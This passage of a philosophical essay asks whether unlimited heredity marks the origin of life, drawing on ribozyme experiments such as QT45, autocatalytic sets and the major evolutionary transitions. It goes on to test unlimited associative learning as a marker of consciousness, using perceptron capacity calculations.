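QT45 must be folded to work as an enzyme but unfolded to serve as a template. At the right concentration of triplets, some of its molecules are folded while others are unfolded, so the folded ones can copy the unfolded ones. Given all 64 triplets, QT45 made its complementary strand with 94.1 per cent of units correct. After 72 days, the yield was 0.24 per cent, and about one in nine of the strands produced had no errors.

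To make QT45 itself from the complementary strand, the researchers had to supply the specific triplets it needed and one ready-made piece of six units. The piece was necessary because QT45 tends to stick to its own template. After 72 days, the yield was 0.17 per cent, and 43 per cent of the strands were perfect. The researchers carried out the two syntheses in separate reactions.

Higgs (2026) goes further than the experiment in saying, in *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?*, that QT45 demonstrates the ability of ribozymes to replicate themselves. Under the standard conditions used by Gianni and colleagues, about a third of QT45 molecules break down within 72 days, much faster than they are replaced. Heredity also needs variations to survive both steps of replication, but the sequence could vary freely only in the synthesis of the complementary strand. Gianni and colleagues say that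 QT45 will probably have to become faster and more accurate before it can sustain its own replication.

The table shows how the kind of help has changed since 1967.

| Experiment | Help from cells or their proteins | Help from the experimenters |
|---|---|---|
| Spiegelman's group | A viral genome and the protein that copies it | Moved the RNA to fresh supplies |
| Mizuuchi and colleagues | The protein-making machinery of *E. coli* | Made, diluted and stirred the droplets |
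| Papastavrou and colleagues | Proteins that multiplied the selected RNA between rounds | Supplied the copying ribozyme, purified strands and selected those that could cut |
| Attwater and colleagues | None in the copying itself | Supplied the ribozyme and triplets, and changed the acidity and temperature |
| Gianni and colleagues | None in the copying itself | Supplied templates, starter strands, triplets and the six-unit piece, and kept the two reactions separate |

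The copying step no longer depends on proteins, and freezing and thawing happen naturally. The remaining difficulty is mostly in supplying the materials. A lifeless world would have to provide both the ribozyme and pure building blocks in the right chemical form.

### Copying without any enzyme

The ribozyme might have arisen by chance. Gianni and colleagues estimate that about one in 10¹⁶ random strands can fold and work like QT45, so about a quarter of a milligram of random RNA of QT45's length would contain one. But Higgs points out that a single copying ribozyme can't copy itself, because it needs another strand as the template. He therefore expects that RNA was already being copied without enzymes before the first ribozyme appeared, so that useful sequences existed in several copies.

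Chemists have found this hard to achieve. Kauffman (2011), in *Approaches to the Origin of Life on Earth*, reports that Leslie Orgel and others had tried for about 40 years without success. In one attempt, a template made only of C units lined up and joined about 14 G units, but the new strand tended to fold up and drop out of solution, so it couldn't serve as a template itself. Fifteen years later, Higgs reports good progress with single steps but still no clear demonstration of copying over several generations.

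One proposal is that early RNA existed as a mixture of short, overlapping fragments. When the fragments separate and pair up again, each can grow by a unit or two along its partner, so no strand has to be copied in one go. But a fragment may pair with the wrong partner. If a short sequence occurs twice in the RNA, a fragment that ends with it can pair in either place and grow into a sequence that was never in the original. Higgs and his co-workers call this scrambling, and it happens even if every unit pairs correctly.

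In the simulations, sequences of 12 to 20 units that fold into a simple loop could persist, but a hammerhead sequence of 44 units barely survived under the most optimistic assumptions. Strands of 12 to 20 units have so few possible sequences that, if the simulations are right, this kind of copying would give RNA limited heredity, or at best put it near the boundary with unlimited heredity. Unlimited heredity would require a better method, such as a good copying ribozyme.

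### What would count against the marker

A laboratory result could count against the claim that unlimited heredity requires life. An RNA would have to copy both of its strands in one place, from building blocks that allow any sequence, and faster than the strands break down. Its copies would have to keep copying themselves in this way for many generations. The experimenters could use ice, heat, rock, sunlight and changing acidity, because a lifeless planet has these, but they could not keep adding purified ribozymes. The RNA would have to lack at least one of the hallmarks of life, such as a boundary. If it had them all, it would be a living system by Birch and colleagues' list, and the result would support their claim.

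Some people would call such an RNA alive, and it would arguably fit NASA's definition. The claim would then hold, but only because they chose a definition that guarantees it. Birch and colleagues couldn't give that answer without abandoning their list.

Failure to make such an RNA is much weaker evidence, because Gianni and colleagues searched only about 10¹³ of the roughly 10²⁷ possible sequences of 45 units. Theory supports Birch and colleagues better, at least for a soup. Higgs describes a simulation on a grid where each site is empty or holds a copying ribozyme, its complementary strand or a useless strand. Ribozymes copy the strands next to them, and the copies move into empty neighbouring sites. When he and his co-workers instead moved all the strands to random sites at every step, useless strands took over and the ribozymes died out unless copying was perfect.

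When the strands stayed where they were, the ribozymes survived even if up to about 14 per cent of copies had a harmful mutation. Szathmáry and Maynard Smith expected mineral surfaces, which are not living systems, to provide this protection from parasites.

So there is a gap in Birch and colleagues' argument. They have good reason to think that long RNA would not last in an unstructured soup, but it might need only a rock to last, rather than a system with all the hallmarks of life.

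The rock would have to help a lot, though. If every error was harmful, the ribozyme would have to copy about 99.7 per cent of units correctly for 86 per cent of copies of a 45-unit strand to escape harm. QT45 copies 94.1 per cent correctly. Gianni and colleagues calculate that an accuracy of 97.4 per cent, which another ribozyme has reached, would keep about 12 per cent of the population active. But they assume that variants multiply in proportion to how well they copy RNA. In a real mixture, a good ribozyme would also copy its inactive neighbours, so their figure may be too high.

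Higgs also finds that ribozymes tolerate more errors in vesicles, small bubbles with a fatty membrane, than on a surface. Vesicles make it easier for several kinds of ribozyme to cooperate, too. This makes it plausible that long RNA became common only inside something like a cell. But the marker works only if vesicles are necessary, and these results just show that they help.

### Life without unlimited heredity

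The marker can still be valid if there is life without unlimited heredity, but the date it gives might then be much too late. Mules are nearly all sterile, but they are not a good example of such life, because their cells copy long DNA every time they divide and pass on any new mutations. A mule's parents, a horse and a donkey, also belong to species with unlimited heredity, so mules do not show that life could exist in a world without it.

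A chemoton whose template has only one kind of monomer is a better example, because neither it nor its ancestors could pass on a sequence. But nobody has built one, and people who think life requires open-ended evolution would not call it alive.

Autocatalytic sets are closer to real chemistry. An autocatalytic set is a group of molecules that speed up one another's formation from simpler "food" molecules. In the smallest case, A helps make B, and B helps make A, though neither helps make itself. Kauffman proposed such sets in 1971, partly because he wanted to know whether life could arise in a universe where DNA and RNA were impossible.

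He argued that autocatalytic sets should be common in varied mixtures. Suppose molecules are chains built from two kinds of unit, and a reaction joins two chains into one. With chains of up to three units, there are 14 kinds of chain and 20 ways to make one by joining two others. With chains of up to ten units, there are 2,046 kinds and 16,388 ways. The number of reactions grows faster than the number of kinds of molecule. If each molecule has one chance in 10,000 of speeding up any given reaction, it speeds up an average of 0.002 reactions in the small mixture and 1.6 in the large one. *Autocatalytic Networks at the Basis of Life’s Origin and Organization* reports that in simulations of this kind, autocatalytic sets become likely once the average is between one and two.

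Experimenters have built autocatalytic sets from nine peptides (short protein chains) and from as many as 16 ribozymes. Xavier, Hordijk and colleagues also found such sets within the metabolism of microbes that live on hydrogen and carbon dioxide (*Autocatalytic chemical networks at the origin of metabolism*, 2020). But peptides and ribozymes are already complicated molecules, and Higgs says nobody has found a self-sustaining set of small molecules by experiment.

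### Can autocatalytic sets evolve?

A set of molecules without a template could have heredity if its offspring inherited its mixture. In a computer model called GARD, fatty molecules gather in small clusters, and those already in a cluster help others join. Supporters of the model argued that a growing cluster could preserve its mixture and pass it on when it split.

Vasas and colleagues disputed this in 2010. According to *Self-Reproduction and Darwinian Evolution in Autocatalytic Chemical Reaction Systems*, they found that networks based on GARD could not evolve because offspring did not inherit the network's composition. *Evolution before genes*, a 2012 paper by some of the same critics and Kauffman, was in part a reply. It used a different model, in which autocatalytic networks could evolve under certain conditions. The two results are compatible because the failure of GARD networks to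 evolve does not extend to every autocatalytic network.

Evolution of this kind can work because some sets contain smaller sets that can start only by chance. Suppose A and B make each other, but neither is present at first. Nothing happens until one of them forms by chance, and then the pair keeps itself going. Two protocells with the same food may therefore differ in whether they contain the pair. Each may pass its condition on to its offspring, so gaining or losing the pair is a mutation.

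The number of conditions is small. The nine-peptide network contains 305 self-sustaining sets, counting the whole network, so it could pass on at most about eight bits. The true figure is probably lower, because a set that produces everything needed for a further reaction will grow to include it. Only sets with no such reaction left to add are likely to last. A network of seven ribozymes has 67 self-sustaining sets but only two of this kind, which amounts to one bit of heredity. The network of 16 ribozymes has only one, so it has no heredity.

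Even that much heredity is hard to observe. Fourteen years after the reply, Higgs wrote that no experiment had convincingly shown fatty clusters inheriting their composition. Some ribozymes copy themselves by joining large pieces of RNA, but *RNA Synthesis by in Vitro Selected Ribozymes for Recreating an RNA World* explains that they have little room to evolve because each piece has a fixed sequence.

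Autocatalytic sets are therefore not an example of unlimited heredity without life. A set that maintained a membrane could be an example of life without unlimited heredity, if people agreed to call it alive. But *Autocatalytic Networks at the Basis of Life’s Origin and Organization* treats such sets as necessary but not sufficient for lifelike behaviour.

### Which came first?

The order in which metabolism, compartments and long templates appeared affects both the marker and the dates it gives. Every known cell has all three, so comparing living cells does not reveal the order directly. One clue in cells is that the working part of the ribosome, which makes proteins, is made of RNA. Higgs considers it virtually certain that RNA was replicating before cells made proteins from genetic instructions. That leaves open whether a metabolism or a membrane came before replicating RNA.

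Compartments could have appeared early, because vesicles form without genes. Kauffman describes work by David Deamer, who made vesicles from fatty molecules in a meteorite and found that they could take in RNA when they dried out and became wet again. An empty vesicle is not alive, and RNA inside a vesicle wouldn't necessarily depend on it.

The role of metabolism is more controversial. *Systems protobiology* describes a majority who think evolution began with molecules like RNA and a minority who think it began with networks of smaller molecules. *The hierarchical organization of autocatalytic reaction networks* takes the minority view, arguing that the chemistry needed to supply RNA's building blocks in quantity would have required earlier networks that could evolve. Orgel had objected that a cycle without enzymes would lose too much at each step to keep going.

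Higgs adds a requirement that many proposed networks fail. A reaction that powers a protocell has to keep going inside it without starting up outside, or it would use up the food there. This is possible if the reaction's rate depends on the square of the catalyst's concentration. Where the catalyst is ten times scarcer, the reaction makes new catalyst a hundred times more slowly, while losses fall only tenfold. The reaction can then die out outside the cell and continue inside it. Copying RNA without enzymes has this squared dependence because two strands have to meet, but the rate of the formose reaction is only proportional to the catalyst's concentration.

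On most RNA-first accounts, long templates could have come before much of what Birch and colleagues list. Higgs, however, concludes that copying RNA could itself have been the first metabolism. If copying counts as metabolism and took place in vesicles, the first protocells with long RNA would already have had a boundary, a metabolism, stored information, growth and reproduction. Stability and regulation are less certain. A metabolism-first account is even more favourable to the claim that unlimited heredity requires life, but it also allows a long period of life or near-life before the marker appeared.

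These accounts give little reason to think that life and unlimited heredity began together. Copying without enzymes seems to favour short strands, and ribozymes that can copy long ones have to arise and improve. *Genome Evolution from Random Ligation of RNAs of Autocatalytic Sets* considers another route, in which ribozymes randomly join the short RNAs of an autocatalytic set into longer ones. Nobody has yet shown that a ribozyme can join strands this way without a template. By either route, heredity would have become unlimited some time after copying began.

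Chemists could narrow the possibilities in two ways. If they found a cycle of small molecules that kept a protocell growing and dividing without RNA, metabolism could have come first. They could also supply the same building blocks to an improved descendant of QT45 on a bare mineral surface and in dividing vesicles. If it lasted for many generations only in the vesicles, Birch and colleagues would have much better evidence that unlimited heredity needs something like a cell. If it also lasted on the mineral, unlimited heredity could have existed before anything that meets the criteria on their list.

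## Do life, sentience and reason form one series of transitions?

Whether RNA could last on a bare mineral matters to the study of consciousness only if the origin of life is a good model for the origin of consciousness, as Ginsburg and Jablonka think it is. They regard these origins as the first two of three transitions, each of which produced beings with a new kind of goal. The third produced beings that reason with symbols, of which humans are the only clear example.

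### Three kinds of being

The scheme comes from Aristotle, who called the source of a living thing's activity its soul. He thought plants can only feed and reproduce. Animals can also perceive, if only by touch, and whatever can perceive can feel pleasure and pain and so has desires. A few living things have all these powers and can also calculate and think. *The Metaphysics of Living Consciousness* (Meincke, 2023) describes how Ginsburg and Jablonka turn this fixed ranking into a sequence in time. The table is based on Ginsburg and Jablonka's own.

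| | Living | Sentient | Symbolically rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle's soul | Nutritive and reproductive | Sensitive | Rational |
| Goal | To maintain itself and reproduce | To satisfy felt needs | To live up to abstract ideals, such as justice and beauty |
| Source of values | The history of the lineage, with fitness as the measure | Feelings, which develop during an individual's life | Cultural norms |
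| What varies | Hereditary traits | What the animal learns and remembers | Culture |
| How selection works | Natural selection over generations | The animal explores and keeps what works | People take up some symbols and drop others |
| Dennett's creatures | Darwinian | Some Skinnerian, all Popperian | Gregorian |
| Marker | Unlimited heredity | Unlimited associative learning (UAL) | Unlimited symbolising |

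A tree in a drought may shed its leaves, which helps it survive. A dog looks for water because it feels thirsty. A hunger striker feels hunger but refuses food for the sake of justice. Each kind of being keeps the goals of the earlier kinds and adds its own, which may conflict with them.

Ginsburg and Jablonka call these transitions teleological, meaning that they concern the goals of organisms, not of evolution. Natural selection has no foresight, and it produced beings with goals in the same way that it produced beings with eyes. The scheme doesn't imply that every lineage is evolving towards reason. On their view, a bacterium's goal of staying alive is its own, whereas a thermostat acts towards a temperature that an engineer chose.

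The row on Dennett's creatures refers to his "tower of generate and test", which *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (Barron, Halina and Klein, 2023) summarises. Darwinian creatures adapt only by natural selection. Skinnerian creatures can also learn by conditioning, Popperian ones can try out actions in an internal model, and Gregorian ones have language and learn from their culture. Ginsburg and Jablonka place the start of sentience partway through the Skinnerian stage, because they exclude animals that can learn only in limited ways, such as *Aplysia*.

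In *Living and Experiencing*, Jablonka and Ginsburg use unlimited symbolising as the marker for the third transition, to reason. They define symbols as learned, conventional signs that refer to things and their relations, refer to one another, and combine according to rules. A call that only ever meant "hawk" would fail the last two conditions. The word "justice" meets them, because people explain it with words such as "fair" and can use it in new sentences. A language with only 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs would have 100 million possible sentences of the form noun, verb, noun. They also adopt Daniel Dor's account of language as a technology for instructing the imagination. When a speaker mentions a blue elephant on a roof, listeners use the words as a rough plan and build the scene from their own memories of elephants, roofs and the colour blue.

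### The case for one series

The best reason to see a single series is that each stage adds something new that can vary and a new process that selects among the variants. Natural selection works on hereditary traits. An animal with UAL can also vary its behaviour during its own life and keep what brings a reward. People can do the same with ideas, and pass on the ones they keep.

The second kind of selection need not involve copying. Saberi explains that Ginsburg and Jablonka use George Price's notion of sample selection, the choice of a subset by some standard of value. A rat that tries ten routes through a maze and settles on the shortest has made such a selection, even though routes do not reproduce.

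A new process of selection can also change the course of an older one. *Consciousness and Learning from the Biosemiotic Perspective* (Sharov, 2022) quotes Jablonka and Ginsburg's example of the peacock, whose tail pattern could evolve only because peahens can tell patterns apart and prefer some to others. If those preferences depend on what peahens perceive and feel, as Jablonka and Ginsburg believe, sentience has shaped bodies as well as behaviour.

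Jablonka and Ginsburg say that open-endedness distinguishes the transitions to life, sentience and reason from others. They use Kant's phrase "purposefulness without purpose" to describe the new possibilities these transitions opened, which no list of particular goals could cover. Flight also gave animals new places to live and new ways to feed, but it didn't give them a new process of selection.

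The three transitions do share this similarity, but the vertebrate immune system has it too. It can make a vast range of antibodies, and it multiplies the cells whose antibodies fit an invader, so it has a new space of variation and a new process of selection. Yet nobody treats it as a fourth kind of being. Ginsburg and Jablonka could reply that the immune system serves the old goal of survival, whereas sentience brings a new goal. But they describe that goal as satisfying *felt* needs, so we would have to know that an animal feels before we could tell that it has the goal. We therefore can't use goals to identify which animals are sentient, although goals can help to explain why sentience matters.

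### What do major transitions have in common?

Biologists and philosophers also disagree about whether the major transitions are all of one kind. As Saberi explains, Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's 1995 list of eight uses two criteria. Some transitions create a new individual out of things that used to reproduce separately, as when single cells became parts of an animal. Others change how organisms store and pass on information. The change from RNA to DNA, the origin of sex and the origin of language meet only the second criterion.

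The biologist Matthew Herron and the philosopher Samir Okasha keep only the transitions that created new individuals, because a uniform category lets people learn about one case from another. Whenever independent units join into a larger one, they have to cooperate, and they tend to divide the labour. Someone who finds these features in the origin of animals can look for them in the origin of insect colonies. The philosopher Brett Calcott compares such similarities to those between species that adapted separately to the same conditions. Birds and bats, for instance, both have wings because both had to stay in the air.

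By this strict criterion, neither consciousness nor language counts as a major transition. When a lineage of animals acquired UAL, its members did not merge into anything larger. People who share a language depend on one another in many ways, but they still have their own children. The origin of protocells qualifies, because molecules that had replicated separately could afterwards replicate only as parts of a cell. So if life began with protocells, only the first of Ginsburg and Jablonka's three transitions meets the strict criterion.

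Dan McShea and Carl Simpson, among others, consider the 1995 list miscellaneous. They object that notions such as complexity and the ability to survive are too vague to unify a list of transitions. Saberi makes the same complaint about information, since the word covers DNA sequences, nerve activity and human speech, which evolved under different pressures. Maureen O'Malley and Russell Powell agree that the list lacks unity but don't think it needs any. They suggest treating the events as turning points, each with its own ecological and evolutionary features.

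Szathmáry replied in 2015 that the two criteria are conceptually separate but connected in practice, because new individuals often need a new way of passing on information. An animal's body, for example, depends on epigenetic inheritance. Herron and Okasha were not persuaded. Even if Szathmáry is right, his reply is a better argument for counting language as a transition than for counting sentience as one. Human societies plainly depend on language, but it is hard to name a new kind of individual that could evolve only after animals had feelings.

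According to Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, Jablonka and Marion Lamb were among the first to argue that the list of major transitions should include the nervous system, and Szathmáry has said that he and Maynard Smith considered adding it. Ginsburg and Jablonka think Maynard Smith and Szathmáry missed it because they concentrated on genes and included no other kind of information before language.

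Nejad Kourki gives a different reason to include it. He proposes that transitions can create new units of organisation, such as tissues and organs, as well as new individuals. In early animals, cells first coordinated their behaviour without specialised cells. Some cells then specialised in coordination, as neurons do, and later formed their own tissues and organs. The first stage is a "transition zero" that came before any nervous system.

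If Nejad Kourki is right, nervous systems belong among the major transitions. That does not show that sentience does too, because a hydra has a nerve net but, on Ginsburg and Jablonka's account, lacks unlimited associative learning (UAL), their marker of sentience.

### Transitions in brains

In *Evolutionary transitions in learning and cognition*, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021) define a cognitive system as one that can learn, and they identify five transitions based on changes in how animals integrate, store and use neural information. Barron and colleagues also identify five, but theirs are changes in computational architecture, or roughly how information moves through a nervous system and how the system stores it.

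| Ginsburg and Jablonka | Barron and colleagues | Barron and colleagues' example |
|---|---|---|
| First nervous systems, with stronger or weaker responses to a repeated stimulus | Decentralised: local connections and no brain | Hydra |
| Central nervous systems, with limited associative learning | Centralised: information flows mostly one way, from the senses through a brain to the muscles | Flatworm |
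| UAL | Recurrent: later stages feed back into earlier ones | Insect |
| Imagination | Laminated: several feedback systems work in parallel and interact | Bird |
| Symbols and cultural learning | Reflective: the brain can modify its own flow of control | Human |

The rows match only roughly. Barron and colleagues give octopuses and vertebrates a laminated architecture and insects a recurrent one, whereas Ginsburg and Jablonka attribute UAL to members of all three groups. The elements of UAL also seem to depend on more than one architecture. In a recurrent brain, a signal can keep circulating after the stimulus ends, which helps an insect link events separated by a gap. But worms with centralised brains can already combine information from several senses and respond differently to a combination than to its parts. If Barron and colleagues are right, some of the abilities UAL requires became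 possible before others.

They object more generally to defining transitions by capacities such as UAL. If a capacity helped the animals that first had it, ordinary natural selection explains it and there is no need to speak of a major transition. If it helped only their distant descendants, natural selection can't explain why it evolved, because selection doesn't act on future benefits. They avoid this problem by supposing that each new architecture spread because it made nervous systems more efficient or robust. New kinds of cognition could evolve later. In the same way, chromosomes may have spread because they reduced conflict between genes, long before they made complex networks of genes possible.

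The first part of this objection seems weak. Ginsburg and Jablonka can say that UAL spread because it was immediately useful, and still call it a transition because it changed what could evolve afterwards. Barron and colleagues say much the same about chromosomes. The second part would be a problem if the brain structures behind UAL had evolved long before animals could use them for learning. Saberi regards whether they did as an empirical question. Animals may first have extended the abilities they had, and genetic changes may then have made the new ways of learning more reliable.

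Saberi sees the two lists as complementary, since one describes the structure of nervous systems and the other what animals can do with them. The claim that cognitive transitions and major evolutionary transitions are separate kinds matters more for Ginsburg and Jablonka's scheme. Major evolutionary transitions create new individuals, while cognitive ones change brains and learning. Under this division, language would move to the cognitive list, and the origin of sex might belong to another kind or to none.

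This division would group sentience with reason and leave out life. Saberi allows that Aristotle's view of life might support a different, equally legitimate series, if that series had a uniform definition and its transitions had similar, specific explanations. Ginsburg and Jablonka can offer a definition, since each of their transitions brings a new kind of goal. Similar explanations are harder to find. Whatever held the first protocells together probably had little in common with the pressures that favoured learning in Cambrian animals or speech in our ancestors.

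Sharov's survey shows how much the number of steps depends on what people count. Jesper Hoffmeyer and Frederik Stjernfelt list eleven steps in the use of signs by living things, with sentience tenth and consciousness eleventh. Sharov's own series starts with simple catalysts that produce more of themselves, which he counts as the origin of life. His second transition is to polymers that copy themselves as templates. On that account, unlimited heredity would come only after the transition to life that it is supposed to mark.

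### "Modes of being"

Ginsburg and Jablonka say that life, sentience and reason are modes of being, not traits like vision, and that no single trait or short definition captures any of them. They mean "modes of being" literally, but the philosophers Browning and Veit (2021), in *Evolutionary biology meets consciousness*, think it works best as a metaphor. Browning and Veit accept that things can go well or badly for a plant, that an animal can also suffer, and that a person can weigh reasons. But they doubt that an abstract similarity between these stages can show that they share more concrete properties. Even if unlimited heredity marks life, that would not show that unlimited learning marks sentience.

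They also ask why there should be exactly three modes, when Dennett distinguishes four kinds of creature. A finer division might reveal more kinds of goal, but it would no longer match Aristotle's three souls.

Imagination strengthens this objection. It is one of Ginsburg and Jablonka's own five neural transitions, and Sharov explains that it qualifies because it adds a new level of selection. An animal that imagines several ways to reach some fruit can reject the bad ones without trying them. Imagination also requires a new kind of memory, for particular events. If a new space of variation and a new process of selection were enough to make a mode of being, imagination should count as one. Ginsburg and Jablonka could answer that an imaginative animal still wants the fruit, so its kind of goal has not changed. The number of modes then depends on how finely one divides goals, and a different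 division could easily give four.

Jablonka and Ginsburg have since written that the transition to symbols is very different from the transition to sentience, though they still hold that all three transitions share features. This is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the shared features are the ones that would make a marker work.

### Did sentience begin with life?

Meincke would remove the second transition, because she thinks experience began with life. She builds on an argument by the philosopher Hans Jonas. A stone can stay the same stone by keeping the same matter, but an organism must keep replacing its matter or die. It therefore has needs that only its surroundings can satisfy. Jonas argued that satisfaction and frustration can make a difference to a being only if it feels something, however faintly. Meincke concludes that an organism without feeling would have no needs or goals.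 On her view, nervous systems enriched experience that already existed.

Jablonka and Ginsburg agree that organisms differ deeply from machines. They call the restless, flexible activity inside every living thing "vivaciousness", and they accept that even a bacterium is a subject in a limited sense, because it has an inside and acts on things outside it. But they deny that it must feel anything. Meincke regards inwardness without consciousness as a contradiction. Jablonka and Ginsburg reply that she has assumed inwardness is mental, and that talk of a cell's "choice" is a metaphorical way of describing its being alive.

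They also repeat Evan Thompson's question of why an organism could not pursue what is good for it without feeling anything. Meincke thinks this question gets Jonas backwards, because Jonas holds that there are no purposes without feeling. The two sides disagree about whether a need has to be felt, and neither gives the other much reason to change its mind. In everyday speech, at least, people say that a plant needs water without meaning that it feels thirsty.

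Jablonka and Ginsburg's best argument is that some living things are unconscious. They ask what it would mean for a living bacterium to be unconscious, and how cells that all feel could make up an animal that sometimes feels nothing. Meincke answers that a whole organism's experience is not the sum of its cells' experiences. But a person under general anaesthetic is still a whole organism that takes in oxygen and replaces its matter. If metabolism were enough for experience, it is hard to see why the anaesthetic would remove it.

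Meincke also argues that evolution is gradual, so simpler forms of consciousness must have come before full consciousness. Jablonka and Ginsburg accept that there were precursors but don't think they had to be conscious. They point out that black differs from white even though there are shades of grey in between. This analogy shows that a gradual change can end in a difference of kind, but not at what stage experience began. Meincke admits that she can't prove her view and suggests giving organisms the benefit of the doubt.

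If she is right, UAL is still a valid marker, since every animal that has it is alive and therefore conscious. But it would date the origin of consciousness billions of years too late, and any reliable marker of life would also be a marker of consciousness.

### What the marker method would lose

The argument for UAL could succeed even if life, sentience and reason did not form one series. Birch and colleagues argue that UAL requires capacities that are jointly sufficient for consciousness, and this might be true even if nobody had ever looked for a marker of life. Browning and Veit, for example, are wary of the parallels with life but still think it highly likely that animals capable of UAL are conscious, mainly because of what such learning seems to require of a brain.

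If the origins of life and consciousness are events of different kinds, the method would lose most of the support it gets from the precedent. A mechanic who has repaired one petrol engine has good reason to expect spark plugs in the next, but not in an electric motor. Similarly, a marker that worked for life would give researchers an idea to try for consciousness, but little reason to expect it to work.

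The third transition, to reason, doesn't provide an independent precedent for a marker of consciousness. Ginsburg and Jablonka describe rational beings as symbol-using, so unlimited symbolising comes close to restating what the marker is meant to reveal. Humans are also the only clear case, and we already know without a marker that humans reason. Life is therefore the only independent precedent, and whether unlimited heredity is a marker of life is still disputed.

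If life, sentience and reason don't form one series, there is also less reason to expect the marker of consciousness to be unlimited. An animal might be able to learn only a few hundred associations, but if these included unfamiliar combinations of stimuli, gaps in time, chains of associations and changes of value, it would seem to need the same hallmarks of consciousness as an animal that could learn millions. Supporters of unlimited associative learning (UAL) would then have to explain what the lack of a limit adds, without appealing to heredity.

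## Is learning open-ended in the same sense as heredity?

Birch and colleagues apply the same test to heredity and to learning. Each counts as open-ended if it has too many possibilities to exhaust in the time available, even if it is constrained. That time can be as long as the age of the universe for heredity, but is the life of one animal for learning.

If unlimited associative learning (UAL) shared only this with unlimited heredity, the resemblance would be slight, because the test is very easy to pass.

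### A billion flowers and sixty associations

Suppose a bee can tell whether a flower has each of 30 features, such as a blue centre, a striped petal or a scent of lavender. There are 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible combinations. If the bee lived for 40 days, or about 3.5 million seconds, and met a new combination every second, it would meet only about one in 310 of them.

Fewer than thirty features would be enough. With 22, there are already 4.2 million combinations, more than the number of seconds in the animal's life. If each combination took a minute to learn, 16 features would give more combinations than it could learn in its lifetime. At one combination a second, even the age of the universe, about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds, is too short to go through the combinations of 59 features.

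A very simple learning device can receive the same billion combinations. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (Tyulmankov, 2024) describes the perceptron, a network with a single layer of adjustable connections. The network multiplies each input by the weight of its connection, adds the results, and answers "yes" if the sum is positive and "no" if it is negative. After a mistake, a learning rule adjusts the weights.

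A perceptron with 30 inputs gives an answer to every one of the billion combinations. But nobody can choose all those answers freely, because there are only 30 weights to adjust. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, worked out how many arbitrary answers such a device can hold. There are 2ᴺ possible sets of yes-or-no answers to N patterns, and a device with d weights can give this many of them:

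C(N, d) = 2 × Σ (N − 1 choose k), summed from k = 0 to k = d − 1

With two weights and four patterns, for example, it can give 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 possible sets of answers. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) restates the result as a fraction. The device can give every set of answers if there are no more patterns than weights, and exactly half of them if there are twice as many patterns as weights. For 30 weights, the formula gives these chances:

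| Number of patterns | Chance that the device can learn a random set of answers |
|---|---|
| 30 | 100 per cent |
| 45 | About 99 per cent |
| 60 | 50 per cent |
| 75 | About 4 per cent |

So the perceptron has an even chance of storing about 60 arbitrary associations, out of more than a billion possible patterns. Each additional feature doubles the number of patterns but adds only two to the number of associations. The formula assumes that no pattern is a weighted sum of fewer than 30 of the others. Yes-or-no patterns sometimes break this condition, which can only reduce the number of sets of answers the perceptron can produce.

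The perceptron treats each feature separately, whereas UAL requires an animal to learn about compounds. Cover's formula also applies when products of features are added as inputs. With one extra input for each of the 435 pairs of features, the device has 465 weights and an even chance of storing about 930 associations, which is still fewer than one for every million patterns.

Similarities between flowers can make the task harder or easier. *Storage of correlated patterns in a perceptron* calculates that capacity can fall below two patterns per input if similar patterns need different answers, as when a bee must tell a good flower from a poor one that looks much like it. Under Cover's condition, however, capacity does not fall below one pattern per input. If flowers that smell of lavender usually have nectar, one rule covers many flowers and the bee need not store them separately. Cover chose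 to study random answers, which contain no such rules, and found that a device trained on them needs many patterns before those patterns determine its answer to a new one.

A bee has far more than 30 connections, and they are not all in one layer, so sixty is not an estimate of its memory. The classic Hopfield network, which can restore a whole pattern from a damaged part, has a different limit. Tyulmankov gives its capacity as 0.138 patterns per neuron if a few errors are acceptable, so a network of 10,000 neurons could store about 1,380 random patterns. Recognising a pattern as familiar takes much less information than restoring it, so the number of patterns a network can recognise grows with its connections, not its neurons. In some newer networks, capacity can grow exponentially with the number of input neurons, but the number of neurons in a hidden layer still limits it. Nobody knows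 a biologically plausible learning rule that would achieve such growth.

### What an animal could learn and what it can keep

How many states a system can be in, how many it can store, and whether it can build on earlier results are separate questions. A row of 30 light switches has about a billion possible settings, but it stores only one at a time, and its current setting doesn't help it reach a better one.

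DNA does better on all three counts. Its possible sequences are practically endless, and selection can keep an improved sequence and build on it.

The perceptron also has more possibilities than it could ever use. If it has 30 suitable patterns to learn, it can learn any of 2³⁰ different sets of answers, so it would pass Birch and colleagues' test if it had only a bee's lifetime to learn them. But it stores few associations, and once it is nearly full, learning a new one will often spoil an old one. It also can't use one association as the basis for the next.

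A perceptron, a single artificial neuron, can learn any of a large number of associations, but very few people would take it to be conscious. Birch and colleagues can agree, because they require all five elements of UAL, and the perceptron has no second-order or trace conditioning. Their argument depends on those elements, since a large number of possible associations would not be enough to exclude the perceptron.

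Of the five, second-order conditioning is most like building on earlier results, because it lets an animal link associations into chains. *Learning and the evolution of conscious agents* calls UAL "generative and recursive" as well as open-ended, and these terms fit such chains better than they fit a long list of flowers. If a chain can include any of the billion compounds at each step, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible chains of five. But an animal with room for 60 links could store only twelve five-link chains with no shared links. How far it can build on earlier learning depends on how long its chains can become and how many it can retain, neither of which can be worked out from the number of possible chains.

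### Lineages and individuals

Heredity and learning also differ in how they produce and preserve change.

| | Heredity | Learning in one animal |
|---|---|---|
| What changes over time | A lineage | An individual |
| How it keeps a change | Copies it into offspring | Updates connections in its own nervous system |
| How it improves | Selection among variants | Correction of errors, and selection among actions it has tried |
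| What happens at death | Offspring still have their copies | The learning is lost unless another animal has learned from it |
| How long results can accumulate | Billions of years | At most one lifetime |

The first difference is that Szathmáry compares the possible hereditary types with all the individuals that ever live, whereas Birch and colleagues compare the possible associations with those one animal can form. Suppose a colony has 50,000 bees and each meets a different combination of the 30 features every second. Together they would meet all 1.07 billion combinations in about six hours. On a count like Szathmáry's, learning about 30 features would therefore be limited, but it is unlimited for the individual bee because it doesn't have the experience of the others.

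Copying also leaves the original in place. If a mutation ruins a gene in one bacterium, its relatives still have the working version. An animal that learns something false may have no other copy of what it knew before. But new learning does not always erase the old. Pavlov found that a faded conditioned response could return after a rest.

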